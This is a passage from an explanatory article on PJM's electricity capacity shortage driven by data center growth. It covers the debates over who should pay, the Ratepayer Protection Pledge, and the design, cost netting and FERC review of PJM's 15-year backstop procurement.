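|---|---|---|
| Backstop purchase | Auction begins by September 2026 | Work begins at once, with no auction date |
| Contract length | 15 years | Undecided |
| Who pays | Suppliers of uncovered new data centers, then suppliers that are short | Staff to consider charging suppliers left short by load growth |
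| Price collar | Two more auctions | Comments due by January 30 |
| Demand forecast | Count only firm large loads | Stricter checks, in place for the 2027 forecast |
| New plant studies | 150 days or less | A separate 10-month track by August 2026 |
| Curtailment | Exempts data centers that agree to it from the first charge | Applies to new large loads without new supply |
| Market reform | In time for May 2027 | Analysis in the first half of 2026, then a work plan |

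Both the White House statement and PJM's reply call for using the backstop without waiting for three failed auctions. But PJM's board wanted to work out the details with members first because the backstop's existing rules were too vague. The board also did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term capacity.

The board's wording on cost was broader than the governors'. A supplier can fall short because of any growth in its area, so a charge based on load growth would not necessarily apply only to data centers. Both left the billing of individual customers to the states.

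The largest addition in the letter was a plan called "connect and manage". Under it, large loads that bring no new supply could still connect, but they would be curtailed before PJM used its regular demand-reduction programs. The Statement would exempt data centers that agree to curtailment from the first round of backstop charges, but it doesn't directly address how curtailment would work.

Connect and manage revived much of the plan that PJM had dropped in October, except that these data centers would still have to pay for capacity. The board argued that the shortage would keep the price at its maximum with or without them, so exempting them would only shift their share of the cost to everyone else. The 2028/29 results show that this depends on how much load is exempted. Taking 5,000 MW of data centers out of that auction would have left the price at the cap and moved roughly $500 million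 a year onto other customers, while taking out all the data center growth would have ended the shortage and lowered the price. PJM later changed its position and asked FERC for permission to leave out new large loads that bring no supply.

The board also gave data centers an incentive to bring their own generation, without requiring it. Under its fast track, PJM would aim to finish studying a new plant within 10 months of the application. It would accept at most 10 projects a year, each with more than 250 MW of unforced capacity and due to open within three years. Developers would put down a $500,000 study deposit, plus $10,000 per megawatt if the plant was paired with a new load and $20,000 if it was not. They would also pay for all the grid upgrades their plant needed.

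The track is open to all fuels, but the Citizens Utility Board argued that its design would in effect limit it to fossil fuel plants. The size requirement supports that concern for solar farms, which would have to be enormous to qualify because they get little credit for reliability. Large batteries would have a better chance.

The board did not commit to extending the price collar at first. It worried that a cap could hide the true price of capacity and discourage new plants, but it also doubted that the market would attract enough plants without one. PJM agreed to the extension in mid-February, meeting one of the governors' main demands within a month.

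### First reactions

The White House did not invite PJM to the event, where Shapiro said the grid operator had been "too damn slow" to connect new plants. A source familiar with his plans told Inside Climate News that he had agreed to attend only if the Statement included a longer price cap.

The Energy Department also blamed PJM, accusing it of forcing nearly 17 GW of power plants offline. That is misleading. PJM's policies can affect whether a plant makes money, but the plant's owner decides when to close it.

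The plan had unusually broad support. Utility Dive reported that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, and the Sierra Club backed it. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, welcomed the announcement. LS Power, an independent power producer, liked the idea of an auction paid for by large loads but opposed extending the price cap.

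Constellation Energy's shares fell 9.7 percent that Friday morning, Talen's 8.7 percent and Vistra's 7.4 percent. All three companies own existing power plants, and a longer price cap and new competitors with guaranteed income would both reduce what those plants could earn.

Lower earnings could also cause some of those plants to close early. Aurora estimated that buying 6.1 GW through the auction might add only 3 GW of supply after these closures, though that depends on how owners respond. CSIS warned that smaller data center companies might be unable to take on 15-year commitments that Microsoft, Google or Amazon could afford.

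Among clean energy groups, Evergreen Action called the Statement's lack of any mention of clean energy "glaring", since wind, solar and batteries made up much of the supply waiting to connect. The Natural Resources Defense Council warned that new gas plants could jump ahead of projects that had waited for years. Vote Solar said that making data centers responsible for their own costs was a step in the right direction, but that the details mattered and PJM still needed structural reform.

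The administration was also blocking some of the supply the region needed. Earlier in January, PJM had told a court that federal action against offshore wind was hurting its ability to provide reliable power. On the day of the White House event, a federal judge allowed Dominion to resume building its $11 billion wind project off Virginia. Five days later, the governors of Illinois and New Jersey (2026) wrote that they supported the price cap and charging data centers for new plants, but insisted that the growth of clean energy must "not be sabotaged".

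## The arguments over who should pay

Almost everyone in the dispute, including the companies that build data centers, now agrees that data centers should pay their own way. They disagree about which costs that covers. Consumer advocates include the higher price that everyone pays for capacity. The technology companies' specific promises are narrower, mostly covering the new power plants and wires they need. Power plant owners want prices to rise until someone builds more supply.

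### Charging data centers for the costs they cause

The case for charging data centers rests on cost causation, the principle that customers whose demand makes a cost necessary should pay it. Joseph Bowring, the market monitor's president, would apply it to the capacity price. He told Utility Dive in July 2026 that data centers should contract for their own generation, and that PJM should hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts for those that can't. Data centers would then no longer affect the price set for everyone else in the main auction, and other customers would no longer bear the risk of PJM buying capacity for data centers that may never open.

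In *Solving PJM's data center problem*, Rutigliano and Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, similarly estimate that the public will pay over 80 percent of the extra capacity costs that data center forecasts cause. The monitor's figures give about the same share, $24 billion of $29.4 billion over four auctions, after a rough correction for what data centers pay.

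The extra cost also falls on places with hardly any data centers. Eighty percent of proposed new data centers are in the territories of three utilities, according to an NRDC fact sheet reproduced by PA Environment Daily (2025). Utilities with 1 percent or less of the data centers pay nearly a third of the increase in capacity costs.

New Jersey's utility commission staff also want data centers to carry the risk. Lahvis and colleagues recommend that state and regional reforms make data centers bear both the costs and the risks of serving them. Inside Climate News reported that the governors and the White House, in their January statement, justified treating data centers differently by calling them "unique" in their size and in the danger they pose to reliable supply.

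The usual reply to the cost-causation argument is that all demand at the peak contributes to a shortage. Applied strictly, cost causation would also mean charging extra to a family that moves into a new house. Its advocates can answer that data centers account for almost all the growth PJM expects, so a special rule for new houses would achieve very little. That answer is less convincing for data centers that opened before the shortage.

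A rule that singles out data centers could also fail at FERC or in court, because the Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination among customers. But the law allows different treatment when customers differ in a way that affects the cost or quality of service, and a customer that needs hundreds of megawatts within two years arguably differs in that way.

NRDC (2026) offered PJM two answers to this objection in June, when PJM was considering whether to cut power to some large loads first. It argued that national reliability rules already endorse cutting off customers without guaranteed service early in an emergency. It also said PJM could avoid mentioning the type of customer by sorting customers by the date they joined the grid, or by separating its own demand forecast from the large projects that utilities add to it.

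A rule based on dates would be easier to defend as neutral but less accurate, because it would exempt a data center that opened in 2024 and could apply to a hospital that opens in 2028. In *PJM Plan Would Improve Grid Reliability, but Not Electricity Prices*, NRDC's Tom Rutigliano says prices won't fall until data centers built before 2027 "pull their weight".

### Paying through the shared market

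Data centers already buy capacity through their suppliers at the same price as everyone else, and their share of the total cost grows with their demand. PJM's board gave this as a reason for keeping them in the auction in January 2026, arguing that an exemption would shift their share onto other customers.

The technology industry has mostly resisted separate treatment that it can't opt out of. The Data Center Coalition opposed PJM's mandatory curtailment plan in 2025, though it also joined four governors in proposing faster grid connections for data centers that bring their own supply. *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions* (Aton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PJM's members rejected staff proposals and backed a plan from the industry group that represents the largest data center companies. Under the plan with the most support, as Utility Dive describes it, suppliers,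 and possibly data centers themselves, would tell PJM how much capacity to buy in a one-time auction. The companies would pay for the extra supply and have a say in how much PJM buys.

A broader argument is that everyone uses data centers. The White House's page for its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists 911 call centers, air traffic control, hospital charts, payroll and Netflix among the services that depend on data centers. Supporters also point to investment and jobs. In July 2025, President Trump celebrated $90 billion of planned private investment in artificial intelligence in Pennsylvania.

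The same could be argued for supermarkets and steel mills, which nobody expects households to subsidize through their electric bills. If data centers paid their full costs, they could pass those costs on in the price of cloud computing or streaming, and the people who used those services most would pay most. Under the current rules, a household in New Jersey pays more for capacity whether or not it uses a new Virginia data center's services.

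Tax revenue has a similar problem. A county with a large cluster of data centers can use the property tax to pay for schools or lower other taxes, but it doesn't share the money with other states, even though the capacity price rises across the region. Growth may therefore benefit that county while leaving a town 300 miles away worse off.

The shared market also spreads the cost of forecasting mistakes. NRDC's *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM* points out that the public pays when PJM buys capacity for data centers that never open, so developers and utilities have little reason to forecast carefully. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, reported in July 2026 that some major projects had been canceled and that local opposition was growing, according to Utility Dive.

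Utilities have some reason to be careful when forecasting data center demand, because local suppliers owe the capacity charge for data centers that PJM expects in their area. But the higher capacity price still applies across PJM. The shared market works well when demand grows slowly and no customer is large enough to move the price, but data centers meet neither condition.

### Letting prices rise

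Power plant owners argue that prices have to rise in a shortage to keep old plants open and get new ones built. America's Power, a trade group for coal-fired plants, made this case to FERC in March 2025 when it opposed the first price cap. PJM's existing rules would have let the price reach about $500 per MW-day, and the proposal would cap it at about $325. America's Power (2025) called the proposal counterintuitive because PJM's board had acknowledged a possible shortage just months earlier. The group argued that owners needed the revenue to keep plants running and developers needed it to keep their projects in the connection queue.

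A high price also gives data centers a reason to use less power at the peak, bring their own supply or build somewhere else, and a price cap weakens all three incentives.

Some power plant owners are wary of long-term contracts too. REV Renewables, LS Power, Middle River Power and Geronimo Power (2026) called PJM's planned backstop procurement "a government-mandated capacity contract" and proposed changes to its design. Their plants would have to compete with new ones with a guaranteed income.

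NRDC's reply is that high prices mostly reward plants that already exist. It estimated in the fall of 2025 that customers would pay $163 billion for capacity between June 2027 and May 2033, and that "virtually none" of the increase would pay for new plants. The estimate rests on three main assumptions:

- The price cap would end after 2027/28, and the maximum price would rise by about 85 percent.
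- Data centers would add 5 to 7 GW of demand a year from 2027 through 2032, while new supply would add only 2 to 3 GW.
- New plants built in response to the July 2024 price would not lower prices before the second half of 2033.

To explain the last assumption, NRDC uses the example of an imaginary developer who had a proposal ready the day after prices jumped. PJM would not accept the application until April 2026, and final approval would come in early 2028. Construction would then take at least two years. The developer would probably wait until the plant was nearly finished to offer it in an auction, because PJM charges heavy penalties for missing a commitment. The first offer would therefore come in 2030, in an auction for power to be supplied three years later.

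Few developers seem willing to commit earlier. Rutigliano and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Large Load CIFP*, estimate that only 215 MW of the 46,500 MW of planned plants eligible for the 2026/27 auction took part. They argue that this makes the auction look about 6 GW tighter than it should, because PJM counts future demand but not the plants that will be running by then. They suggest that PJM buy some capacity after the main auction, once the plants are closer to opening.

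NRDC's $163 billion figure is the entire capacity bill for six years, but people often misread it as an increase in customers' bills. Behr (2025), in *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*, described it that way, and NRDC's own phrase, "another $163 billion", is easy to read that way. NRDC estimates that the bill would be about $60 billion over a similar period if data centers had to bring their own capacity, so the amount in dispute is closer to $100 billion.

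"Virtually none" is also a slight exaggeration. If 2.5 GW of new supply arrived each year and sold at the auction price, new plants would collect roughly $11 billion of the $163 billion, or about 7 percent, by the end of the period. But developers planned many of those plants years before prices rose, so the high price doesn't explain all of them.

PJM has since extended the price cap through 2029/30, which would cut about $26 billion from NRDC's estimate if both added years cost the same as 2028/29. NRDC also predicted that an average family would pay about $70 more a month by 2028. At the actual price for 2028/29, capacity for a home that needs 3 kW will cost its supplier about $29 a month in total.

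NRDC's price forecast has held up well. NRDC expected the annual bill to reach $27 to $30 billion without a cap, and PJM's rerun of the 2028/29 auction without the collar came to $29.7 billion. Removing the collar added almost no capacity in the rerun, which also supports NRDC's argument about where the money would have gone.

Generators have a better case on keeping old plants open. Rutigliano and Lang-Ree (2025), in *PJM's Board Must Protect the Grid*, call it "silly" to think plants will close without prices near the cap, since capacity had cost less than $200 per MW-day for six years. But owners closed about 54,000 MW of plants between 2011 and 2023, and low prices probably contributed. In NRDC's preferred scenario, capacity would cost $7 billion a year by 2030, or about $140 per MW-day. That is less than the roughly $149 per MW-day that a combined-cycle gas plant could save by retiring,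 according to the monitor's 2025 estimate. Most such plants would stay open because they also earn money from selling energy, but some less profitable plants might close.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers lack money. NRDC's *Trump Wants PJM to Give the Gas Industry a Multibillion Gift* argues that transmission delays, equipment, siting and permits are the real obstacles, and that any plant that can get built should easily find a buyer. If so, raising the price further would mostly enrich existing owners. PJM and the New Jersey staff believe developers also need income they can count on for longer than a year, but even then a very high price for one year would do little to help.

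### Bringing new supply

Under NRDC's October 2025 proposal, PJM would keep buying capacity for existing customers and ordinary growth. New data centers could connect, but they would not have guaranteed service in a shortage until they added supply. When a new plant entered the auction on behalf of a data center, an equal amount of that data center's demand would get guaranteed service permanently. Imports or agreements to cut demand would count only while they remained available.

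Whether this helps other customers depends on whether the supply is really new. Amazon has a contract with Talen Energy for 1,920 MW to supply its data centers in Pennsylvania, including a campus beside Talen's existing Susquehanna nuclear plant. Suppose a region has 100,000 MW of supply and needs 98,000 MW, and a data center then adds 1,920 MW of demand. If it signs a contract with an existing plant, the surplus falls from 2,000 MW to 80 MW. If it builds a new plant of the same size, the surplus stays at 2,000 MW. (The example ignores reserves and reliability discounts.)

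Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board says in the group's *Data center distress* that contracts with old plants leave "less available capacity for the rest of us". Such a contract can still add supply if the plant would otherwise have closed, or if the money pays for an upgrade. Owners have an incentive to claim that a plant was about to close, so regulators would need to check.

Many existing clean energy deals would also contribute little capacity. Large companies have been signing contracts with wind and solar farms for more than a decade, but Canary Media's *PJM’s old way of getting power built isn’t working* notes that these deals have focused more on buying clean energy than on having capacity available when the grid is under the most stress.

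Gas turbines are a harder problem because they are in short supply. A technology company can afford to outbid an ordinary developer for a turbine, but that doesn't increase the number available over the next few years, and the turbine may go to another region. For example, Crusoe, a data center developer, is powering a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, with its own gas generation and batteries, which doesn't ease PJM's shortage.

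Still, if a data center is going to open in PJM anyway, other customers are better off if it brings a turbine. They could pay more for capacity later, because PJM bases the maximum capacity price on the cost of a new turbine, and a bidding war for turbines would eventually raise that maximum.

Using batteries avoids the wait for gas turbines. NRDC estimates that small batteries and other resources near customers could give data centers guaranteed service three to five years sooner than new gas plants, for a net cost that could be as little as 20 to 30 percent higher. NRDC favors clean energy, so its cost estimate needs independent checking. But many data center companies would probably pay more to open three years earlier.

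PJM's Rebecca Carroll estimated that covering a 60 GW shortfall over the next decade with new supply would cost about $180 billion, according to Energy Connects' *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom*. NRDC argues that customers could spend about as much on old plants as new clean supply would cost. The totals are similar, but the comparison is a little unfair because the region would need most of the old plants even if it built the new supply.

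### What the technology companies have promised

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and pay its full cost. The table compares the main promises in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) with the questions they leave open.

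| Promise | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Pay for power from "new or otherwise additive" plants to meet new demand | What counts as additive, where the plants must be and when they must open |
| Pay for all new delivery infrastructure their data centers require | How to divide the cost of an upgrade that also helps other customers |
| Pay for the power and infrastructure whether they use the electricity or not | What happens if a company and a utility can't agree on a rate |
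| Offer backup generators in a shortage "whenever possible" | Who decides what is possible |

The first promise covers only new demand, so it excludes data centers that were already running. The missing deadline matters more, because a company could pay the full cost of a plant that opens in 2032 and still raise everyone's capacity price from 2028 until then. The pledge includes a general commitment to protect consumers from price hikes, but none of the specific promises requires companies to compensate other customers for a higher auction price.

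In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), President Trump says the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs, but the pledge itself contains no such guarantee.

More than 200 utilities, data center developers, cooperatives and states joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July. According to the White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the pledge now covers 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That percentage measures how widely the pledge applies, but it is little evidence of how well the pledge protects anyone.

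The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has less support from governors in PJM than elsewhere. Its July version lists 23 governors, all Republicans, and only four of them lead PJM states: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. The governors of Virginia, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Illinois did not sign, although all five states backed the January statement. Virginia and New Jersey got new governors within days of that statement. The signatories promised to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions".

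The White House credits the pledge with billions of dollars in savings, but all seven of its examples come from outside PJM's market. One is an arrangement between the Indiana utility NiSource and Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, which the White House expects to return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. Several others also involve utilities that own power plants and can negotiate a single deal covering supply and wires. Distribution utilities in restructured states such as New Jersey don't own plants, so they can't easily copy those deals.

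Bowring told Utility Dive that companies cannot meet the pledge under PJM's current rules, however sincere they are, because their demand raises the price in an auction they share with everyone else. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, mainly blames state law in *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection*. Bowring's explanation fits PJM better, since customers in a state with ideal laws would still pay the regional capacity price.

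Nobody can enforce the pledge as written. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, argue that the pledge and state rates for data centers provide a workable framework, but only if legislatures, commissions and governors turn the promises into binding rules. McLaughlin (2026), in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*, reported that North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked for the promises to be made binding on the day Duke Energy joined the pledge in July.

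The House passed a ratepayer protection bill on September 16, 2026. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reported that analysts thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections. The bill would only require state regulators to consider a protection standard, which they could then reject. In the Cato Institute's *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement, Cato energy expert says*, Travis Fisher argues that the pledge and the bill have the right goal but that "neither has much force behind it".

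### Three costs that people confuse

A promise that data centers will pay their own way may mean that they will pay for a new power plant, for the higher price of all capacity, or for the loss if nobody needs the plant. The example of a single 1,000 MW data center shows how different these costs are.

At recent ratios, PJM would need about 940 MW of unforced capacity to serve the data center. If a new gas plant counts for 79 percent of its size, that requires a plant of about 1,200 MW, which would cost about $3.6 billion at $3,000 per kilowatt. The companies' pledge covers this cost more clearly than any other.

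The effect on the capacity price depends on how tight the market is. The last auction was already at the cap, so one more data center of this size would have worsened the shortage without changing the price. On the steep part of the demand curve, with no collar and no extra supply, the same data center would raise the price by about $67 per MW-day. Across 138,000 MW, that is $3.4 billion a year. Utilities with their own plants would avoid some of that cost, but one year of higher prices could still cost other customers nearly as much as the whole plant.

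Paying for the plant removes this second cost only once the plant is running and PJM counts it in the auction. Buying capacity for other customers may not remove it either. NRDC (2026) warned PJM in February that new supply for ordinary growth would bring no price relief as long as large loads stayed in the main auction without their own supply. The monitor and NRDC keep suggesting separate markets because a separate auction for data centers would address the price effect directly.

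The third cost arises if the data center never opens. Suppose someone signs a 15-year contract for the 940 MW at $513 per MW-day, Brattle's estimate of the price needed to support a new turbine. The contract costs $176 million a year. Reselling the capacity at $325 would recover about $112 million, leaving a loss of roughly $65 million a year. But if many data centers never opened, the auction price would fall too. At $50 per MW-day, the loss would be about $159 million a year, or $2.4 billion over the contract.

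Whoever signed the contract takes that loss. A technology company would pay it out of profits, but a utility would try to recover it from its customers unless the data center had put up enough collateral. NRDC therefore wants PJM to buy only for companies that volunteer to pay. It argues that if PJM relies on suppliers that must serve everyone, "the public becomes the ultimate guarantor of that commitment".

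## Fifteen-year contracts for new power plants and how to divide their cost

PJM plans to start taking bids on March 1, 2027, from developers who want long contracts to build new power plants. This backstop procurement would fill the 6,831 MW gap left by the 2028/29 auction, and suppliers would pay for it for up to 15 years. FERC delayed an earlier version in September 2026, mainly over how to divide the cost. Since then, utilities have lowered their data center forecasts so much that PJM may buy only a small part of what it planned.

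### How the plan changed between March and July

Consumer advocates quickly objected to the plan's cost rules. In response to PJM's March 5 presentation, the Joint Consumer Advocates said they expected PJM to divide the cost among zones or suppliers, even those that didn't serve data centers. They also warned that PJM might buy too much and leave existing customers paying for unneeded plants.

PJM's board opened a new fast-track negotiation on April 8, although the White House and the governors had written in January that no more negotiations were necessary. Two days later, PJM published its proposal, which called for an auction in 2027. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the following week that an auction that late "does not fit" what the governors and the White House wanted, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*.

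In May the board moved the auction up to September 2026. Its chair, Paula Conboy, said that waiting until 2027 would put reliability at greater risk because data center demand was growing so fast (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*).

In June, PJM's members instead backed the joint plan from utilities and the Data Center Coalition. The plan would have PJM buy only as much capacity as suppliers and data center companies asked for. It won more than two-thirds of the vote, which PJM weights so that each membership sector counts equally.

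The board rejected this plan on July 27 because, as PJM explained in the decision letter, voluntary subscriptions might not cover the shortfall. This is a real weakness of the plan. If companies had signed up for 3,000 MW, PJM would still have been more than 3,800 MW short, and a company that signed up for nothing would have had the same reliability as those that paid.

But subscriptions would also have tested the forecasts, because a company is unlikely to commit to 15 years of payments for a data center it doubts it will build. The board instead took its target from an auction that relied on utilities' forecasts, and utilities lowered those forecasts within a few months.

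PJM filed the board's version at FERC on July 31. In its June proposal, PJM (2026) had called the purchase a one-time step that should not replace its wider review of the market, and said it wanted to return to competitive markets afterward.

### Private deals first, then a central purchase

PJM wants data center companies and developers to make their own deals where they can. On June 9, it invited both to submit proposals by July 21, and it assigned a consultancy, CRA, to match them. PJM expected the first matches in August and more rounds over the next six to nine months.

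Each private contract for a new plant lowers the amount of capacity PJM has to buy. Under the July design, set out in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM also subtracts large loads' commitments to cut their own demand and new plants in utilities' approved resource plans. Without these deductions, PJM could buy capacity for a data center that had already arranged its own.

A developer that finds no partner can bid in the central purchase. Once it has bid, it can't switch to a private deal unless PJM rejects the bid.

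*PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement (FERC Docket ER26-3380)*, in the newsletter ElectronEconomics (2026), argues that this splits new demand into two tracks, one covered by private contracts and one whose costs are shared. PJM's central purchase could end up covering the riskier customers. A large technology company with good credit can sign directly with a developer, while a speculative project that can't find a partner stays in the forecast, and PJM buys capacity for it at other people's risk.

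Only new capacity qualifies, including batteries as well as power plants, and it must be running by June 1, 2032. A new plant may take over the grid connection of one that is closing if the owner announced the closure by April 10, 2026. Companies that pay customers to cut demand can also bid, but they must name the sites and show contracts for the full 15 years, which few shops or factories would sign.

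The contracts all end in May 2043, regardless of when the plant opens. A plant that is ready for June 2028 would get 15 years, while one that opens at the 2032 deadline would get 11. Since a developer may wait three or four years for a gas turbine, many gas plants would probably get 11 to 13 years. Projects that win a contract would still have to go through PJM's normal connection process, with no priority in the queue.

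PJM ranks the bids by opening date and then by cost. Suppose a battery developer offers 100 MW from 2028 at $600 per MW-day, and a gas developer offers 100 MW from 2031 at $450. PJM would choose the battery, even though it would cost about $5.5 million more a year. That makes sense if the shortage is urgent, but if data centers arrive late, the extra money will have bought capacity before it was needed.

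Winning developers each receive the price they bid, unlike in the regular auction. PJM limits only the average price, to $555 per MW-day. If it buys 3,000 MW at $450, for example, it can buy another 1,500 MW at $765 and still meet the limit. The $555 limit is the highest price the 2028/29 auction could have reached in most of the region without the price collar, and is about 8 percent above the $513 that Brattle estimated a new gas turbine would need.

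Because the limit is published, developers know roughly how much they can ask for. A developer that could build for $450 may bid closer to $555 if it expects little competition. Only a few projects may be competing for the first places, because the rules favor early opening dates.

### What customers would pay after auction revenue

At $555 per MW-day, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.38 billion a year, or $20.8 billion over 15 years. But that is the total plant owners would receive, much of it from the regular capacity auction.

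Every plant with a contract has to offer its capacity in the regular auction at a price of zero, so that it is almost certain to sell. PJM then pays the owner the difference between its contract price and what it earned there:

top-up = (contract price − auction price) × capacity delivered

If an owner with a $555 contract earns $325 in the auction, the top-up is $230. If the auction price later rises above the contract price, contracts of this kind normally require the owner to pay back the difference. To calculate these payments, PJM uses the average price the plant received in the main auction and the smaller ones that follow.

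The table shows the yearly cost of the top-ups if the average contract price is $555.

| Auction price per MW-day | Top-up per MW-day | Cost for 6,831 MW | Cost for 630 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $505 | $1.26 billion | $116 million |
| $175 | $380 | $947 million | $87 million |
| $325 | $230 | $573 million | $53 million |
| $555 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column uses the low estimate that Jefferies analysts gave after utilities cut their forecasts. Before netting, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year.

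Netting also affects who pays, because PJM's special rules for dividing the cost cover only the top-ups. The rest goes through the regular auction, where suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand. At $325, that part comes to about $810 million of the $1.38 billion. So even if states made data centers pay for all the top-ups, other customers would still help pay for the new plants through their ordinary capacity charges. They would get larger reserves in return, but new data centers are the main reason the region needs those reserves.

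Filling the gap would reduce the risk of outages, but it would not by itself lower the auction price. On the demand curve for 2028/29, the price at exactly the required amount of capacity would be about $444 without the collar, still above the cap. PJM would need roughly 1,600 MW beyond the requirement before the price fell below $325.

The top-ups alone would add little to an average bill. If PJM spread $573 million across the whole region by peak demand, a home with a 3 kW peak would pay about $10 a year. But the cost would not fall evenly. If one zone with a 25,000 MW peak had to pay 40 percent of the total, a home there with the same 3 kW peak would pay about $28 a year.

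The top-ups cost most when the auction price is low. This is a reasonable trade for the region as a whole, because a drop in the auction price from $325 to $50 would save far more on ordinary capacity than it would add in top-ups. A zone with a large share of the contracts and plenty of its own power plants could still lose, since it would gain little from the lower price.

### FERC's order of September 29

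PJM had planned to take bids from September 30 to October 21 and choose winners by December 2, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). FERC accepted the plan one day before bidding was due to start but suspended it for five months, the longest suspension the Federal Power Act allows.

FERC also ordered a paper hearing, in which it bases its decision on written arguments and evidence. The energy lawyer Duwve (2026) lists three subjects for it: how to divide the cost, what a transmission owner owes if it leaves PJM, and how much collateral suppliers must provide. The list does not include the contract length, the $555 limit or the netting of auction revenue.

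PJM says FERC largely accepted the plan. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that FERC only partially approved it and focused on concerns about cost allocation. Both descriptions are fair, but the second better conveys what was at stake. FERC left most of the purchasing rules in place but reopened the parts that determine who pays and who bears the risk.

In its July paper, PJM wrote that if states had no rules for charging new data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". Under its fallback rule, PJM would charge everyone in the zone, including households.

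FERC opened a case of its own so that it could impose changes after the hearing, but it encouraged PJM to avoid that process by filing a better plan. A PJM filing was probably faster, because FERC can accept reasonable new rules from PJM without first finding the existing ones unjust.

The Energy Department intervened in early October to support FERC. The department's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to comply promptly, use accurate and transparent demand data, and make large users pay for the power plants and infrastructure that serve them. It also called for large users to be free to build, bring or buy their own capacity.

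The department's most specific suggestion was to track each data center project after PJM buys capacity for it. According to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the department argued in a rare filing at FERC that knowing whether a project had opened or had been "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" would help assign costs to the right customers. PJM's board had already decided in July to create a registry of large loads, which could hold this information.

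In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's separate proposal for curtailing data centers without new supply, which made the backstop more important to PJM's plans (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

PJM filed its amended backstop plan on October 29. The amendments changed the rules on all three subjects of the hearing, according to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), an article on PJM's news site, Inside Lines. Utilities would report their new large loads before bidding opens on March 1. Bidding would close on March 28, and PJM would set the final target on April 28 and announce the winners on May 10. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so a decision is likely by about December 28.

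Under the new schedule, developers must decide whether to spend money on a bid before they know if PJM's target is closer to 6,800 MW or to 630 MW. But the delay gives data center companies several more months to sign private contracts, and PJM can subtract the capacity under those contracts from its target.

### Dividing the cost by growth instead of peak demand

PJM divides the cost of the contracts in two steps, first among zones and then among the suppliers in each zone. It wants to base the first step on growth in demand, although it divides the cost of ordinary capacity according to peak demand.

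| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand before growth | 20,000 MW | 30,000 MW |
| Growth from new data centers | 3,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Share of cost by peak demand | 40% | 60% |
| Share of cost by growth | 75% | 25% |

If the top-ups cost $100 million a year, zone A pays $40 million if the cost is divided by peak demand and $75 million if it is divided by growth in demand. Dividing it by growth fits cost causation better, because three-quarters of the new demand is in zone A.

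But new data centers don't necessarily pay these costs. If suppliers in zone A share the $75 million according to peak demand, the zone's new data centers, which account for 3,000 of its 23,000 MW, pay 13 percent, or about $9.8 million. Everyone else in the zone pays the remaining $65.2 million. In zone B, new data centers pay about $0.8 million of the $25 million.

Together, the data centers would pay less than $11 million of the $100 million, although their growth is the only reason for the purchase. If the cost were split by peak demand across both zones, they would pay about $7 million. The growth formula on its own therefore moves most of the cost from households in zone B to households in zone A. Moving it to data centers requires changing the split inside each zone.

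PJM leaves the division of costs among customers to the states and the distribution utilities. Under the July design, the utility would assign each customer a share of the zone's contracts, following any instructions from its state regulator, and PJM would bill suppliers accordingly. If the utility assigned no shares, PJM would use peak demand instead. Under the board's letter, PJM would also count the new loads in its forecast, so a data center with no summer peak on record would still owe something.

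The October filing changes how PJM measures growth. In July, PJM proposed using the difference between the summer 2026 and summer 2028 figures in its January 2026 forecast. Both figures were predictions, and the resulting shares would have stayed fixed for all 15 years. PJM now wants to start from the actual summer 2026 peak and count only firm growth in large loads up to the 2028/29 delivery year.

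For example, suppose a utility had expected 1,000 MW of data centers by 2026 and 3,000 MW by 2028. Under the July formula, its growth is 2,000 MW. But only 600 MW had opened by the summer of 2026, and the utility then cut its 2028 forecast to 1,500 MW. Under the October formula, its growth is 900 MW. The July rules would have made its customers pay for more than twice as much growth as the utility still expected.

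If the utility still expected 3,000 MW in 2028, the October formula would give it 2,400 MW, because more of the growth would still be ahead. A delayed data center therefore adds to the zone's share instead of being left out of the calculation.

The new October formula gives utilities a reason to report too few data centers, because a utility that reports less firm growth gets a smaller share of the cost. If the unreported data centers are built anyway, the whole region will have thinner reserves. Critics worried for years that utilities reported too many, but PJM will now have to check for data centers that utilities leave out as carefully as it checks the ones they report.

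PJM's amended plan also removes one way to avoid the cost. The July version would have let some city-owned utilities and cooperatives opt out if they couldn't assign the cost to the data centers in their forecast. They would have needed written support from the governor, their regulator and the data center company. Areas that meet their needs through state programs to reduce peak demand can still opt out if they have a plan lasting at least five years.

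### Collateral and the cost of leaving PJM

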